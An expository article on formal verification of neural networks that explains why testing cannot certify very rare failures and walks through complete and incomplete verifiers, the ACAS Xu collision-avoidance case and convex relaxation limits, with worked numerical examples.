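# What formal verification of neural networks can certify about rare failures

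## Rare failures, and why a proof differs from a test

Formal verification of neural networks is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network never gives a forbidden output for any input in a stated set. It extends program verification to neural networks. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces program verification to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always halts and gives the right number. Verification is of interest for safety mainly because some failures are too rare for testing to find.

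Once trained, a neural network is a fixed function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of some sensors, and returns another list. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, σ. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write layer i as z_i = σ(W_i z_(i−1) + b_i) in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, and the network f applies all the layers in order. The most common σ in verification research is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Albarghouthi's smallest example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), has one input and one output.

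A function like this always gives the same output for the same input, so a given input either always causes a catastrophic failure or never does. Failures are therefore rare when the inputs that cause them seldom occur. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, makes the same point about software in general. A fault always causes a failure when circumstances activate it, so the probability of failure is the probability that those circumstances occur.

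An invented network shows how little it takes. Suppose thirty sensors each give a reading between 0 and 1, and the network computes

f(x) = max(0, ½ − x₁) + max(0, ½ − x₂) + … + max(0, ½ − x₃₀).

Suppose an output above zero applies a vehicle's brakes, and an output of exactly zero leaves them off, causing a catastrophe. The output is zero only when all thirty readings are at least ½. If the readings are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 2^-30, or about once in 1.07 billion uses. The weights are all 1 or −1, so none of them looks odd, and a million random tests would have less than a one in a thousand chance of exposing the flaw.

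### How far testing reaches

Suppose a network fails with unknown probability p on each use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the distribution met in use and sees no failure. The chance of a clean run like that is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, the tester rules out every p for which a clean run would have had a chance below 5%. The boundary solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

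p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand tests without a failure therefore support a claim that the rate is below 0.3%, while a claim that it is below one in a billion requires three billion tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The general form is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives exact limits for any number of failures in n tests. Its upper limit is the value of p at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur with probability α/2, where 1 − α is the confidence level of the two-sided interval. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the interval to harmful answers from language models and gives the upper limit for zero failures as 1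 − (α/2)^(1/n). Setting α = 0.10 gives the bound above.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts at on the order of 10^-9 (one in a billion) per flight hour or less. Rushby reconstructs the figure as follows. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, log about 10^7 hours in total. If the design has a hundred potentially catastrophic failures, and none should happen in the life of the fleet, the probability of each must be no more than about 10^-9 per hour.

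In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to measure such a rate. For a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission, one copy of the system would have to run for about 1.14 million years before its first expected failure. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still need 114 years. To meet the same target, a system that reads its sensors ten times a second can have a failure rate of at most 2.78 × 10^-15 per reading. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 10^15 tests without a failure.

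Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improving trend, but they estimated that for one program, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take 340,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If the versions failed independently, three that each fail once in a million runs would almost never fail together. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

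Three billion tests are sometimes feasible. A graphics processor can run a network with a few tens of thousands of weights that many times in minutes. Butler and Finelli's formula reduces the million years to 1.32 years for a system that receives one input a day, provided each test takes a tenth of a second. It is harder to obtain three billion independent inputs with the same distribution as those the system will receive in use, and to judge each output reliably. Rushby insists that testers select inputs with exactly the probabilities of real operation, and he puts the lowest failure rate that such testing can measure in practice at about 10^-4.

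A failure rate no longer applies if the inputs in real use are distributed differently from those it assumed. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, gives the example of a program with two branches, one of which took 99% of the test runs. If real use splits evenly between the branches, his worst-case bound on the failure rate grows about seventeenfold. The braking network's failure rate can rise far more. It was one in a billion on the assumption that the sensors were independent. If something makes all the sensors rise and fall together, so that they give the same reading, the network fails half the time, even though its weights haven't changed.

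### The question a verifier tries to settle

Verification begins with two choices: a precisely defined set X of inputs, the input region, and a condition ψ that the output has to satisfy. Together they make up the specification. The question, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write it, is whether

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)).

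A verifier is a program that tries to prove this. Most verifiers search for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output breaks ψ. If the search shows that none exists, the property holds.

For the braking network, let X be every combination of thirty readings between 0 and 1, and let ψ be "the output is above zero". Each term shrinks as its reading grows, so the output is lowest when every reading is 1. The output there is zero, which is a counterexample to ψ. If we restrict the region to inputs whose first reading is at most 0.4, the first term is at least 0.1 and the others are never negative, so the output is at least 0.1 everywhere in the region. This is a complete proof of ψ for the infinitely many inputs in that region. Proofs for real networks are harder to find, and the methods for finding them are described next.

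Choosing ψ is harder than it looks. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can mathematically define what it is to recognise a cat in a picture, and that people use deep learning for such tasks because they can't. So researchers almost always verify that particular things must or must not happen, rather than prove the whole network correct. For example, a network that steers an aircraft away from collisions might be required to turn right when an intruder approaches from the left. The property they study most is local robustness, which can be specified with almost no knowledge of the task. X is the set of inputs within a small distance ε of one input, and ψ requires the network to classify all of them the same way.

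A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. A sound verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample, and incomplete if it may return "unknown". Definitions vary slightly. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts genuine counterexamples as part of soundness, while Liu and colleagues put them under completeness and treat finishing in finite time as a separate property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls an algorithm complete if it recognises every true property as true.

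The condition "given enough time" matters a lot in that definition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the field's annual competition, in which every problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, and "unknown" or a timeout earns none. A wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as fifteen correct answers earn. When two verifiers give conflicting answers, the one that reports a violation must produce the counterexample, and the organisers check it by running it through the network. Anyone can check a counterexample this way, but an answer of "proved" without supporting evidence is harder to check, which is why soundness matters so much more than speed.

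### From a proof to a failure rate

Let B be the set of inputs whose outputs violate ψ. The failure rate in use is the probability that an input falls in B, which depends on the distribution of inputs. Testing estimates that probability for the distribution the tester sampled. A proof shows that no input in X belongs to B, so the failure rate is zero for any distribution confined to X. This holds whether the sensor readings are independent or correlated, and even if an adversary chooses the inputs from X.

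If a fraction q of inputs falls outside X, the proof still guarantees a failure rate of at most q. But anyone who wants to claim one failure in a billion must then show that q is below one in a billion, and showing this by sampling again takes three billion samples, all inside X. Ensuring that inputs lie in X by other means, such as a simple check that rejects any input outside it, avoids the need for this sampling.

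Engineers are rightly suspicious of a failure probability of zero. Rushby, building on an idea of Bev Littlewood's, shows how to make sense of it. Call software perfect if it would never fail however long it ran. Perfect software contributes nothing to the failure rate, and at worst imperfect software fails every time, so

P(failure) ≤ P(the software is imperfect).

The right-hand side is a degree of belief: how much one doubts the argument for perfection. It isn't calculated directly from a count of test runs. A proof can greatly reduce this doubt, but only as far as one trusts everything that connects the proof to the world. Rushby says that connection can fail in two ways. Engineers may misunderstand the system's requirements, which he thinks is the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, or they may write the requirements incorrectly in formal language.

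For a neural network, the case that proof escapes the limit of testing comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. The verifier reaches an answer: a sound verifier returns a proof that f(x) satisfies ψ for every x in X.
2. The specification captures the catastrophe: every catastrophic output breaks ψ.
3. The proof holds of the running system: wherever the proof shows that f satisfies ψ, the output of the deployed machine satisfies it too.
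4. The region contains the inputs that arrive: every input the system meets in use lies in X.

Conclusion: the system never produces the catastrophic output, and nobody had to run it a billion times to find out.

The argument is valid. Any input that arrives lies in X, so the network's output on it satisfies ψ. The running system's output then satisfies ψ too, so it is not the catastrophe. The difficulty is in the premises, and a system must meet all four at once. Even the premise about the running system, which looks safe, can fail, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers, as Ladner and colleagues note, run networks in finite-precision arithmetic. The following sections examine each premise, first for networks with fixed-size numerical inputs and then for language models, which take open-ended text and produce randomly sampled answers.

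## Complete verifiers: a proof or a counterexample

A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off when its input is negative. If we fix the state of every ReLU in a network, each layer only multiplies, adds and sets some numbers to zero, so the network is a linear function of its inputs. The inputs that produce a given pattern of states form a region with flat sides. Finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function over such a region is linear programming, which has fast algorithms. A complete verifier uses this to either rule out a violation in every on/off pattern or find a pattern that contains one.

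Checking every pattern is hard because n ReLUs have 2^n of them. The braking network has thirty ReLUs, so it has about 1.07 billion patterns, and the catastrophe occurs only in the one where all thirty are off. Random testing would find that pattern only by luck, but a little algebra is enough to find it directly. Thirty nonnegative terms add up to zero only if each is zero, so every reading must be at least ½. Most of the skill in complete verification lies in arguments like this one, which settle many patterns without checking them individually.

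### Four cases by hand

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), z = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the specification is that z never reaches 2.5. With two ReLUs there are four patterns.

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs in this case | z | Largest z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2, wherever x₁ = 1 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2, at (1, 1) |
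| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four cases cover the whole square, so the true maximum is 2. That proves the specification.

We now count any z above 1.999999 as a failure. When both ReLUs are on, z = 2x₁, so failures occur where x₁ is above 0.9999995. These inputs form a strip along the right-hand edge of the square, 0.0000005 wide and almost exactly 2 high, so its area is about one millionth. (The other cases add two triangles at the corners, too small to matter.) The square has area 4, so failures occupy about 2.5 ten-millionths of it. By the 3/n rule, a tester who draws inputs uniformly needs about 12 million draws for a 95% chance of hitting one. The verifier needs only the first row of the table. The maximum there is 2, which exceeds the threshold, so the verifier returns a point with x₁ = 1, such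 as (1, 0).

The comparison is a little unfair to testing. Because z rises steadily towards the right-hand edge, a search that follows the slope uphill, as most attacks on neural networks do, would find this failure in a few steps. But if the same search were looking for 2.5, it would stop at 2, and that wouldn't show that nothing higher exists elsewhere.

### Handing the cases to a solver

Researchers first tried general-purpose solvers for problems with many cases, which existed before neural network verification. One kind, the SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true at once. To use one, an engineer writes each ReLU with input a and output h as "either a ≥ 0 and h = a, or a ≤ 0 and h = 0", then adds the input region and the negation of the desired property. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there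 is no solution, the property holds. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, point out that in the worst case the solver splits a network of n ReLUs into 2^n sub-problems, and they report that this also happens in practice.

Mixed-integer programming turns the either/or into a number. In the small network, the input a = x₁ + x₂ of h₁ lies between −2 and 2. We add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and require

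h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ a, h₁ ≤ 2δ, h₁ ≤ a + 2(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the second and fourth conditions force h₁ = a, and the ReLU is on. If δ = 0, the first and third force h₁ = 0, and it is off. Everything here is linear except the demand that δ be a whole number, so the solver starts by dropping that demand. When δ can be anything from 0 to 1, adding the last two conditions gives 2h₁ ≤ a + 2, or

h₁ ≤ ½a + 1,

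which is a sloping line that lies on or above the ReLU over the whole range. The relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its maximum is never below the true one, because relaxing a condition only adds possibilities. The solver then restores the whole-number demands one at a time. This method finds the exact optimum in principle. But in the experiments of Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, its running time grew exponentially with the number of 0-or-1 variables.

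Reluplex (from "ReLU" and "simplex") puts off splitting ReLUs into cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming that keeps a value for every variable and repairs broken constraints one after another. Reluplex gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU. Katz and colleagues show this on a network with one input x, two hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds them. They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. The program starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. To keep the sum right, it raises the first neuron's output to 0.5 as well. That neuron's input is still zero, so the program raises the input to match. This makes x = 0.5 and the second neuron's input −0.5, which satisfies every constraint without splitting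 any ReLU into cases. The program splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

Reluplex also saves work in two other ways. It keeps narrowing the range of each ReLU's input, and once the range lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU's state is settled. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. When a case ends in a contradiction, Reluplex works out which split caused it. If it was the fifth of eight splits, Reluplex can undo the last three at once.

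### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a system then in development to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with others. ACAS Xu gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees a second) or strongly (3 degrees a second). Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than three megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network to use. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, so it has 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90.

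Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had ended in failure, the 3/n rule would show only that the failure rate was below two in a million. Katz and colleagues instead wrote down ten properties. One requires the network to advise a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved this property for the relevant network in about five and a half hours, with 58,914 splits.

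Testing the ten properties took 171 separate checks, since several properties applied to dozens of networks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time on five. The proofs that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead took a few minutes to a quarter of an hour per network on average. The slowest proof took just over two days. Katz and colleagues also ran eight much simpler checks on four SMT solvers and on Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, with a four-hour limit. Two of the SMT solvers completed none and the other two completed two each. Gurobi completed three, each within about a second, but timed out whenever the check required splitting. Reluplex completed all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

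Thirty-five of the 36 counterexamples broke the same property, which said that "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. On inspection, this behavior turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the property. The last counterexample was a real defect. When the vertical separation is large, the network used after a "weak left" should either repeat that advice or report no conflict. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and retraining was planned to remove it.

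Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness around five inputs of one network. Around the first input, Reluplex found a point within a distance of 0.05 where the network gave different advice, but proved that there was none within 0.025. Around the fifth, it proved robustness at every distance they tried, taking six seconds for 0.01 and four hours for 0.1. All these results rely on rounded arithmetic, which Reluplex uses for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

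### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers now use branch and bound. The verifier takes a case, at first the whole input region, and quickly computes a limit on how bad the output can get there. If the limit satisfies the specification, the verifier discards the case along with every pattern inside it. If not, it picks a ReLU whose state is still undecided, splits the case into one where the ReLU is on and one where it is off, and repeats the process on each. The limit usually comes from bound propagation, which computes limits layer by layer through the network. For the two-neuron network, the sloping lines from the mixed-integer encoding are enough.

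To prove again that z never reaches 2.5, the verifier adds the two lines:

z ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The limit of 3 is too high to prove the specification. It occurs where x₁ = 1, so the verifier tries such a point, say (1, −1), on the real network and gets 2. The point breaks the specification only in the relaxed network, so it is a spurious counterexample. (With the threshold at 1.999999, it would have been a genuine one, and the search would have ended here without any splits.) The verifier then splits on h₁. When h₁ is off, z = h₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1 ≤ 2, so the specification holds. When h₁ is on, z ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1, which still reaches 3 at (1, 1). Splitting that case on h₂ leaves z = 2x₁ or z = x₁ + x₂, and neither exceeds 2.

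The verifier had to settle only three cases instead of four, because one limit covered both patterns with h₁ off. In a larger network, a single limit near the top of the tree can settle an enormous number of patterns. The search must also end, because there are only finitely many ReLUs to split. Once all of them are fixed, the network is linear and linear programming gives an exact answer.

### Limits that take the splits into account

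Early branch-and-bound verifiers passed every case to a linear-programming solver, which enforces the splits but is slow and gains little from graphics processors. Bound propagation is much faster and can handle many cases at once on these processors, but it made only partial use of each split. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) fixed this.

The problem already appears in the small network if the output is y = h₂ − h₁. Consider the case with h₁ on. The split provides two facts: h₁ equals x₁ + x₂, and only inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 belong to the case. Plain bound propagation uses the first fact and the sloping line for h₂ to get

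y ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1 − (x₁ + x₂) = 1 − ½x₁ − 1½x₂.

This has a maximum of 3 over the square, at (−1, −1). But x₁ + x₂ is −2 at that corner, so the corner is outside the case. β-CROWN uses the second fact by adding β(x₁ + x₂) to the right-hand side, for any β ≥ 0. The added term is never negative inside the case, so the result is still a valid upper limit on y. With β = 1 it becomes 1 + ½x₁ − ½x₂, which is at most 2, and y reaches 2 at (1, −1).

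In a full network, every split gets its own β, which is a Lagrange multiplier. The verifier improves these values with a few steps of gradient ascent, much as in training a network. It can stop at any point and still be sound, because every β ≥ 0 gives a valid limit, and poor choices only make the limit looser. Wang and colleagues prove that with the best choices, their method matches the linear-programming solver when both start from the same limits on the inner neurons. Their method can also do better than the solver, because it can keep improving those inner limits.

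The multipliers can also show that a case contains no inputs. Suppose the region only includes inputs with x₁ ≥ ½. Then h₁ and h₂ can't both be off, because their inputs add up to 2x₁, which is at least 1. If both were off, z would be 0, and subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) and β(x₁ − x₂) would give a limit of −2βx₁, which is at most −β. This limit falls without end as β grows, which shows that the case is empty. Plain bound propagation misses many such cases, so verifiers built on it sometimes had to call a slow solver to stay complete. β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete without such a solver.

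Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour per property. A verifier based on linear programming averaged 2,368 seconds and about 1,000 branches, and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN, using the same rule for choosing splits, averaged 226 seconds and about 510,000 branches, and ran out of time on 6%. It was faster because it computed thousands of times more bounds per second, though each bound need not be tighter than the linear programming solver's. Much of that speed came from the graphics processor.

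### Choosing which neuron to split

The rule in that comparison, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each possible split would improve the limit and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. A second rule, filtered smart branching, takes BaBSR's top few candidates, tries each split and recomputes the limits before choosing one. In Wang and colleagues' test, this reduced the average time from 226 seconds to 118. The order of splits doesn't affect whether the final answer is right, but a useless split near the top of the tree doubles the work below it.

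*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks further ahead, trying two successive levels of splits for each candidate. Because this takes a lot of computation, the method does it only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice adds the most work. In one version, the score depends on how many other neurons the trial settles. If a split settles *a* neurons on one side and *b* on the other, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). This favors balanced splits, so five on each side scores about 2.3, while nine and one scores about 0.8. The trials can also reduce the number of splits needed, because a neuron that is off on both sides of a trial split is off throughout the case, and the verifier never has to split it. Davis and colleagues added lookahead to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and to α,β-CROWN, the verifier built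 around β-CROWN, and solved up to 57% more problems.

The spurious counterexample from a failed limit can also guide the choice of which neuron to split. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, split the neuron that contributes most to the error at that point. In the two-neuron network, the first such point was (1, −1). There, the input of h₁ is 0, and the sloping line gives 1 while the ReLU gives 0. The input of h₂ is 2, where the line and the ReLU agree. The whole error comes from h₁, so their method would split h₁. A neuron with a wide range of inputs can be a poor choice by this measure. In their example, one neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4, but at the spurious point the error is 1 for the first neuron and 2 for the second.

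Li and colleagues' *E-Globe* looks for real inputs with bad outputs and favours splits that match the on/off pattern found there. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, instead use the rankings to pick out troublesome neurons and compute joint limits on several of them before any splitting starts. With this method, Marabou solved 49% more problems. These gains are useful but modest compared with the number of patterns, which can double with every undecided neuron.

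### ACAS Xu nine years later

The ACAS Xu properties are now a standard benchmark. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe included 186 questions about them, with the first four properties applied to all 45 networks, and allowed 116 seconds per question. Three verifiers answered every question: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and refuted it in 47, including the cases on which Reluplex had run out of time. Some of the progress is due to faster hardware, and developers have had years to tune their programs to a public benchmark. But complete verifiers now reliably reach an answer for networks of this size and properties of this kind.

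The competition also included a deliberately basic program, SuperSimple, which never splits. It looks for a counterexample by following the slope of the output. If it finds none, it tries to prove the property by bound propagation, first in a plain form and then by adjusting the slopes of its lines to tighten the limits. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples and missed nine, although the same kind of search easily handles the two-neuron network. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties, and its limits were too loose to prove the other 85.

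## Incomplete verifiers: bounds that may be too loose to decide

An incomplete verifier such as SuperSimple relies entirely on the bounds it computes. Branch and bound computes the same kinds of bounds for every case it creates, so their tightness also determines how many splits a complete verifier needs.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives every neuron a lowest and a highest possible value, and pushes these ranges through the network one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each range as a midpoint μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

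μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The new range runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so applying the ReLU to both ends of the range gives the range of its output. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the two-ReLU network, x₁ and x₂ both have midpoint 0 and radius 1. The input of h₁ is x₁ + x₂, which gets midpoint 0 and radius 2. The input of h₂ is x₁ − x₂, which gets the same range because |W| drops the minus sign. Each ReLU then outputs a value between 0 and 2, so IBP bounds their sum z between 0 and 4. The true maximum of z is 2, but IBP returns "unknown" when asked whether z stays below 2.5, because its upper bound of 4 is above 2.5.

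The ranges for h₁ and h₂ are exact, and the error arises only when IBP adds them. h₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), and h₂ only at (1, −1), so no input makes both equal 2. But the two ranges don't include the information that the neurons share their inputs.

This error compounds in deep networks. Suppose a network took the same sum and difference ten times in a row, with no ReLUs in between. Two rounds turn x₁ into 2x₁ and x₂ into 2x₂, so after ten rounds the outputs lie between −32 and 32, but the computed intervals double every round and end at ±1,024. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a similar effect in digit classifiers when they used intervals in place of tighter limits on some of the inner neurons. The lower limits on the outputs moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

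### Lines

CROWN avoids much of this by expressing its limits as linear functions of the network's inputs. Take a ReLU whose input a lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, so that the ReLU may be on or off. Then

λa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), for any λ from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with slope λ. A ReLU that is always on or always off needs no approximation.

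To find an upper limit, CROWN starts at the output and works backward. It replaces each undecided ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. Then it writes the ReLU's input in terms of the previous layer, and repeats this until only the network's inputs are left. In the two-ReLU network, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is ½a + 1, the same sloping line as in the mixed-integer encoding. Adding the lines for h₁ and h₂ again gives z ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The x₂ terms cancel, which can't happen with intervals, so CROWN's limit is 3 instead of 4. The remaining slack comes from the lines, and because 3 is still above 2.5, the answer is still "unknown".

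Plain CROWN picks each lower slope λ by a fixed rule. α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable and tunes them by gradient ascent. A one-input example shows what this can gain. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(x + 1), for x between −1 and 1.

The second ReLU is always on, so f(x) = ReLU(x) − ½x − ½, and its minimum is −½, at x = 0. Replacing the first ReLU with its lower line λx gives f(x) ≥ (λ − ½)x − ½. A slope λ of 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −1, while a slope of ½ removes the x term and gives the exact minimum, −½. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound, just as any β ≥ 0 does in β-CROWN.

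For the two-ReLU network, α-CROWN still gives an upper limit of 3. Both ReLUs have positive weights in z, so this limit uses only the upper lines, which l and u fully determine.

### What each answer means

A proof from an incomplete verifier is as strong as one from a complete verifier. The computed limit is never below the true maximum, so if the limit is under the threshold, the true maximum is too, however crude the method. For example, IBP's limit of 4 proves that z never reaches 4.1.

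An "unknown" result is not evidence of failure or of safety, and nobody can convert it into a failure rate. Suppose we want to verify that z stays below 2.5, below 1.999999 and below 0.5. CROWN's upper limit on z is 3, so bound propagation alone returns "unknown" for all three. In fact, z never reaches 2.5, exceeds 1.999999 on about 0.000025% of the input square, and reaches 0.5 on about 52% of it. The result is the same whether the network never fails, fails extremely rarely or fails about half the time.

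A bound that is too loose to decide a property over the whole input region can still prove it for part of that region. CROWN's inequality z ≤ x₁ + 2 proves that z stays below 2.5 wherever x₁ is less than 0.5, which covers three quarters of the square. Only the remaining quarter needs a tighter bound or a split.

When a verifier returns "unknown", a counterexample may still exist even if an attack has failed to find one. Gowal and colleagues attacked a small digit classifier on an image of an eight, using 200 steps of gradient search from each of ten random starts, and the classifier still labeled the worst image they found an eight. An exhaustive search over the same region found an image that the classifier labeled a two.

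### The convex relaxation barrier

As long as the verifier approximates each ReLU separately, no other choice of lines would lower the limit from 3 to 2. The lines h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l) enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. A shape is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Verifiers use convex shapes because linear programming works on them. At the input (1, −1), the triangles allow h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2, so z = 3 remains possible even if the verifier solves the relaxed problem exactly.

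*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a large family of verifiers cannot give tighter bounds than the best convex relaxation of each layer's nonlinear step taken by itself. The family includes IBP, CROWN and several methods that had looked different because they solve the dual problem.

To find out how much the ceiling matters, they computed the best result it allows. This meant solving linear programs for the neurons of each network, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. Two of their digit classifiers each had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and were tested against changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One had been trained on attacked images and the other with a loss based on a verifier's bounds.

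| Training | Wrong, or broken by an attack | Proved robust by the best relaxation | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked images | 15.86% | 38.41% | 45.73% |
| With a verifier's limits | 13.39% | 82.76% | 3.85% |

The attack did about equally well on both networks, but the relaxation could prove more than twice as many images robust on the second. For the first network, a much faster and cruder method left 71.34% of images unproved, and the best relaxation reduced this only to 61.59%. On ordinary and attack-trained digit classifiers, the largest radius that the relaxations could certify was also 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded, and the true radius lies between them. Salman and colleagues could check only ten images per network for this comparison.

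One way past the barrier is to approximate each ReLU together with the separate inputs that feed it, instead of only their sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a relaxation of this kind. It works perfectly on the two-ReLU network. Since x₁ is at most 1, h₁ is at most 1 + x₂ when it is on. When it is off it is 0, which is also at most 1 + x₂, because x₂ is at least −1. By the same reasoning, h₂ is at most 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives

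z ≤ (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2,

which is exact and proves the specification without a single split. On benchmark networks, a fast algorithm built on the tighter relaxation proved more than the best possible method under the old barrier could.

Rewriting a network without changing the function it computes can sometimes make the triangle bounds exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that this is possible for convex piecewise-linear functions of one input, but that no ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs has exact triangle bounds. For example, if the network is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and both inputs are between 0 and 1, the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

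Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that a relaxation that accounts for how a ReLU's input depends on the other neurons in its layer gets this example right. But they also prove that no such refinement works for every network. In one example, the first layer can output (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1). Any convex set containing the first two pairs must also contain (1, 1), because it lies halfway between them. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) and at least 1 at every pair the first layer can produce. The relaxation therefore can't give a lower bound above 0, although the true minimum is 1, and this error grows in proportion to the last layer's weights.

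The same thing happens when a relaxation handles many layers at once. Even one that treated 99% of a network's layers jointly and perfectly would be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount on some network. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier and have checked their proofs in the proof language Lean. Splitting the inputs into suitable pieces removes the error, which is why complete verifiers split them. These are worst-case results, though. Every relaxation is badly wrong on some networks, but the network someone wants to verify may not be one of them.

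### Training networks to be provable

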